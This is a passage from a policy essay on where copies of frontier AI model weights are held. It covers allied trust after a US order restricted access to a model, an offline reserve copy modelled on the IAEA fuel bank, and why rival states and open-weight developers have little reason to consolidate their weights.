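A government that gives up its own copy needs to trust that the remote service will continue. The June order damaged that trust. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the US government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" through a secret letter issued without warning. When the government first relaxed the order on 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while ministries and hospitals abroad that depended on the model had to wait.

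A developer could offer such customers reserved capacity and compensation for interruptions, at its own expense, but only the US government could promise to let the service continue. It might do so in a treaty that limited the reasons for cutting off an ally and required notice. The United States would give up some freedom to act in an emergency, but allies would have less reason to ask for their own copies.

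The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan is a possible model for an AI backup. An eligible country can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails and it cannot find another. For AI, one encrypted copy of the weights could be kept offline in a secure data centre outside the United States, with the key held separately. This would add a domain, but it could replace copies in ten countries. The participating governments would also have to pay for chips that normally did other work but could run the reserve copy at short notice. The United States would have to agree to this before a crisis, because it could otherwise block the release of the key.

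Some governments would refuse even then, because they want to adapt a model in secret or keep it running during a war. They could instead use a weaker open-weight model, which the United States could not switch off.

### Rival states and published weights

None of these offers gives the United States much influence over copies in China. A Chinese developer cannot earn chips by consolidating its weights if American policy is to deny it those chips. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Denying chips may slow a rival's progress, but it leaves the United States little to offer in a negotiation, a difficulty American officials also had with Belarus.

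China has its own reasons to protect closed models from foreign spies and criminals, and it could order its companies to hold fewer copies without an international agreement. A mutual limit with another country would be harder, since neither could confirm that the other had no hidden copies. Each could still limit its own copies, because removing a poorly guarded copy protects the country that holds it whatever the other does.

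Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so there is nothing to consolidate. Their developers gain users and influence by letting people run the models themselves. They would stop publishing weights only if someone offered them more than they gain from it, or if a government forbade it. The rules above do neither, because the 2025 American control covered only closed weights and the duties in the European code end when a developer publishes the weights.

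The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 also leaves out open-weight models (Park, *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*). A company that earns its revenue by selling access to a closed model has little reason to give the weights away just to avoid the cost of complying. A company that earns little from access might publish its weights if a government charged it for every site that held closed weights but charged nothing for published ones.
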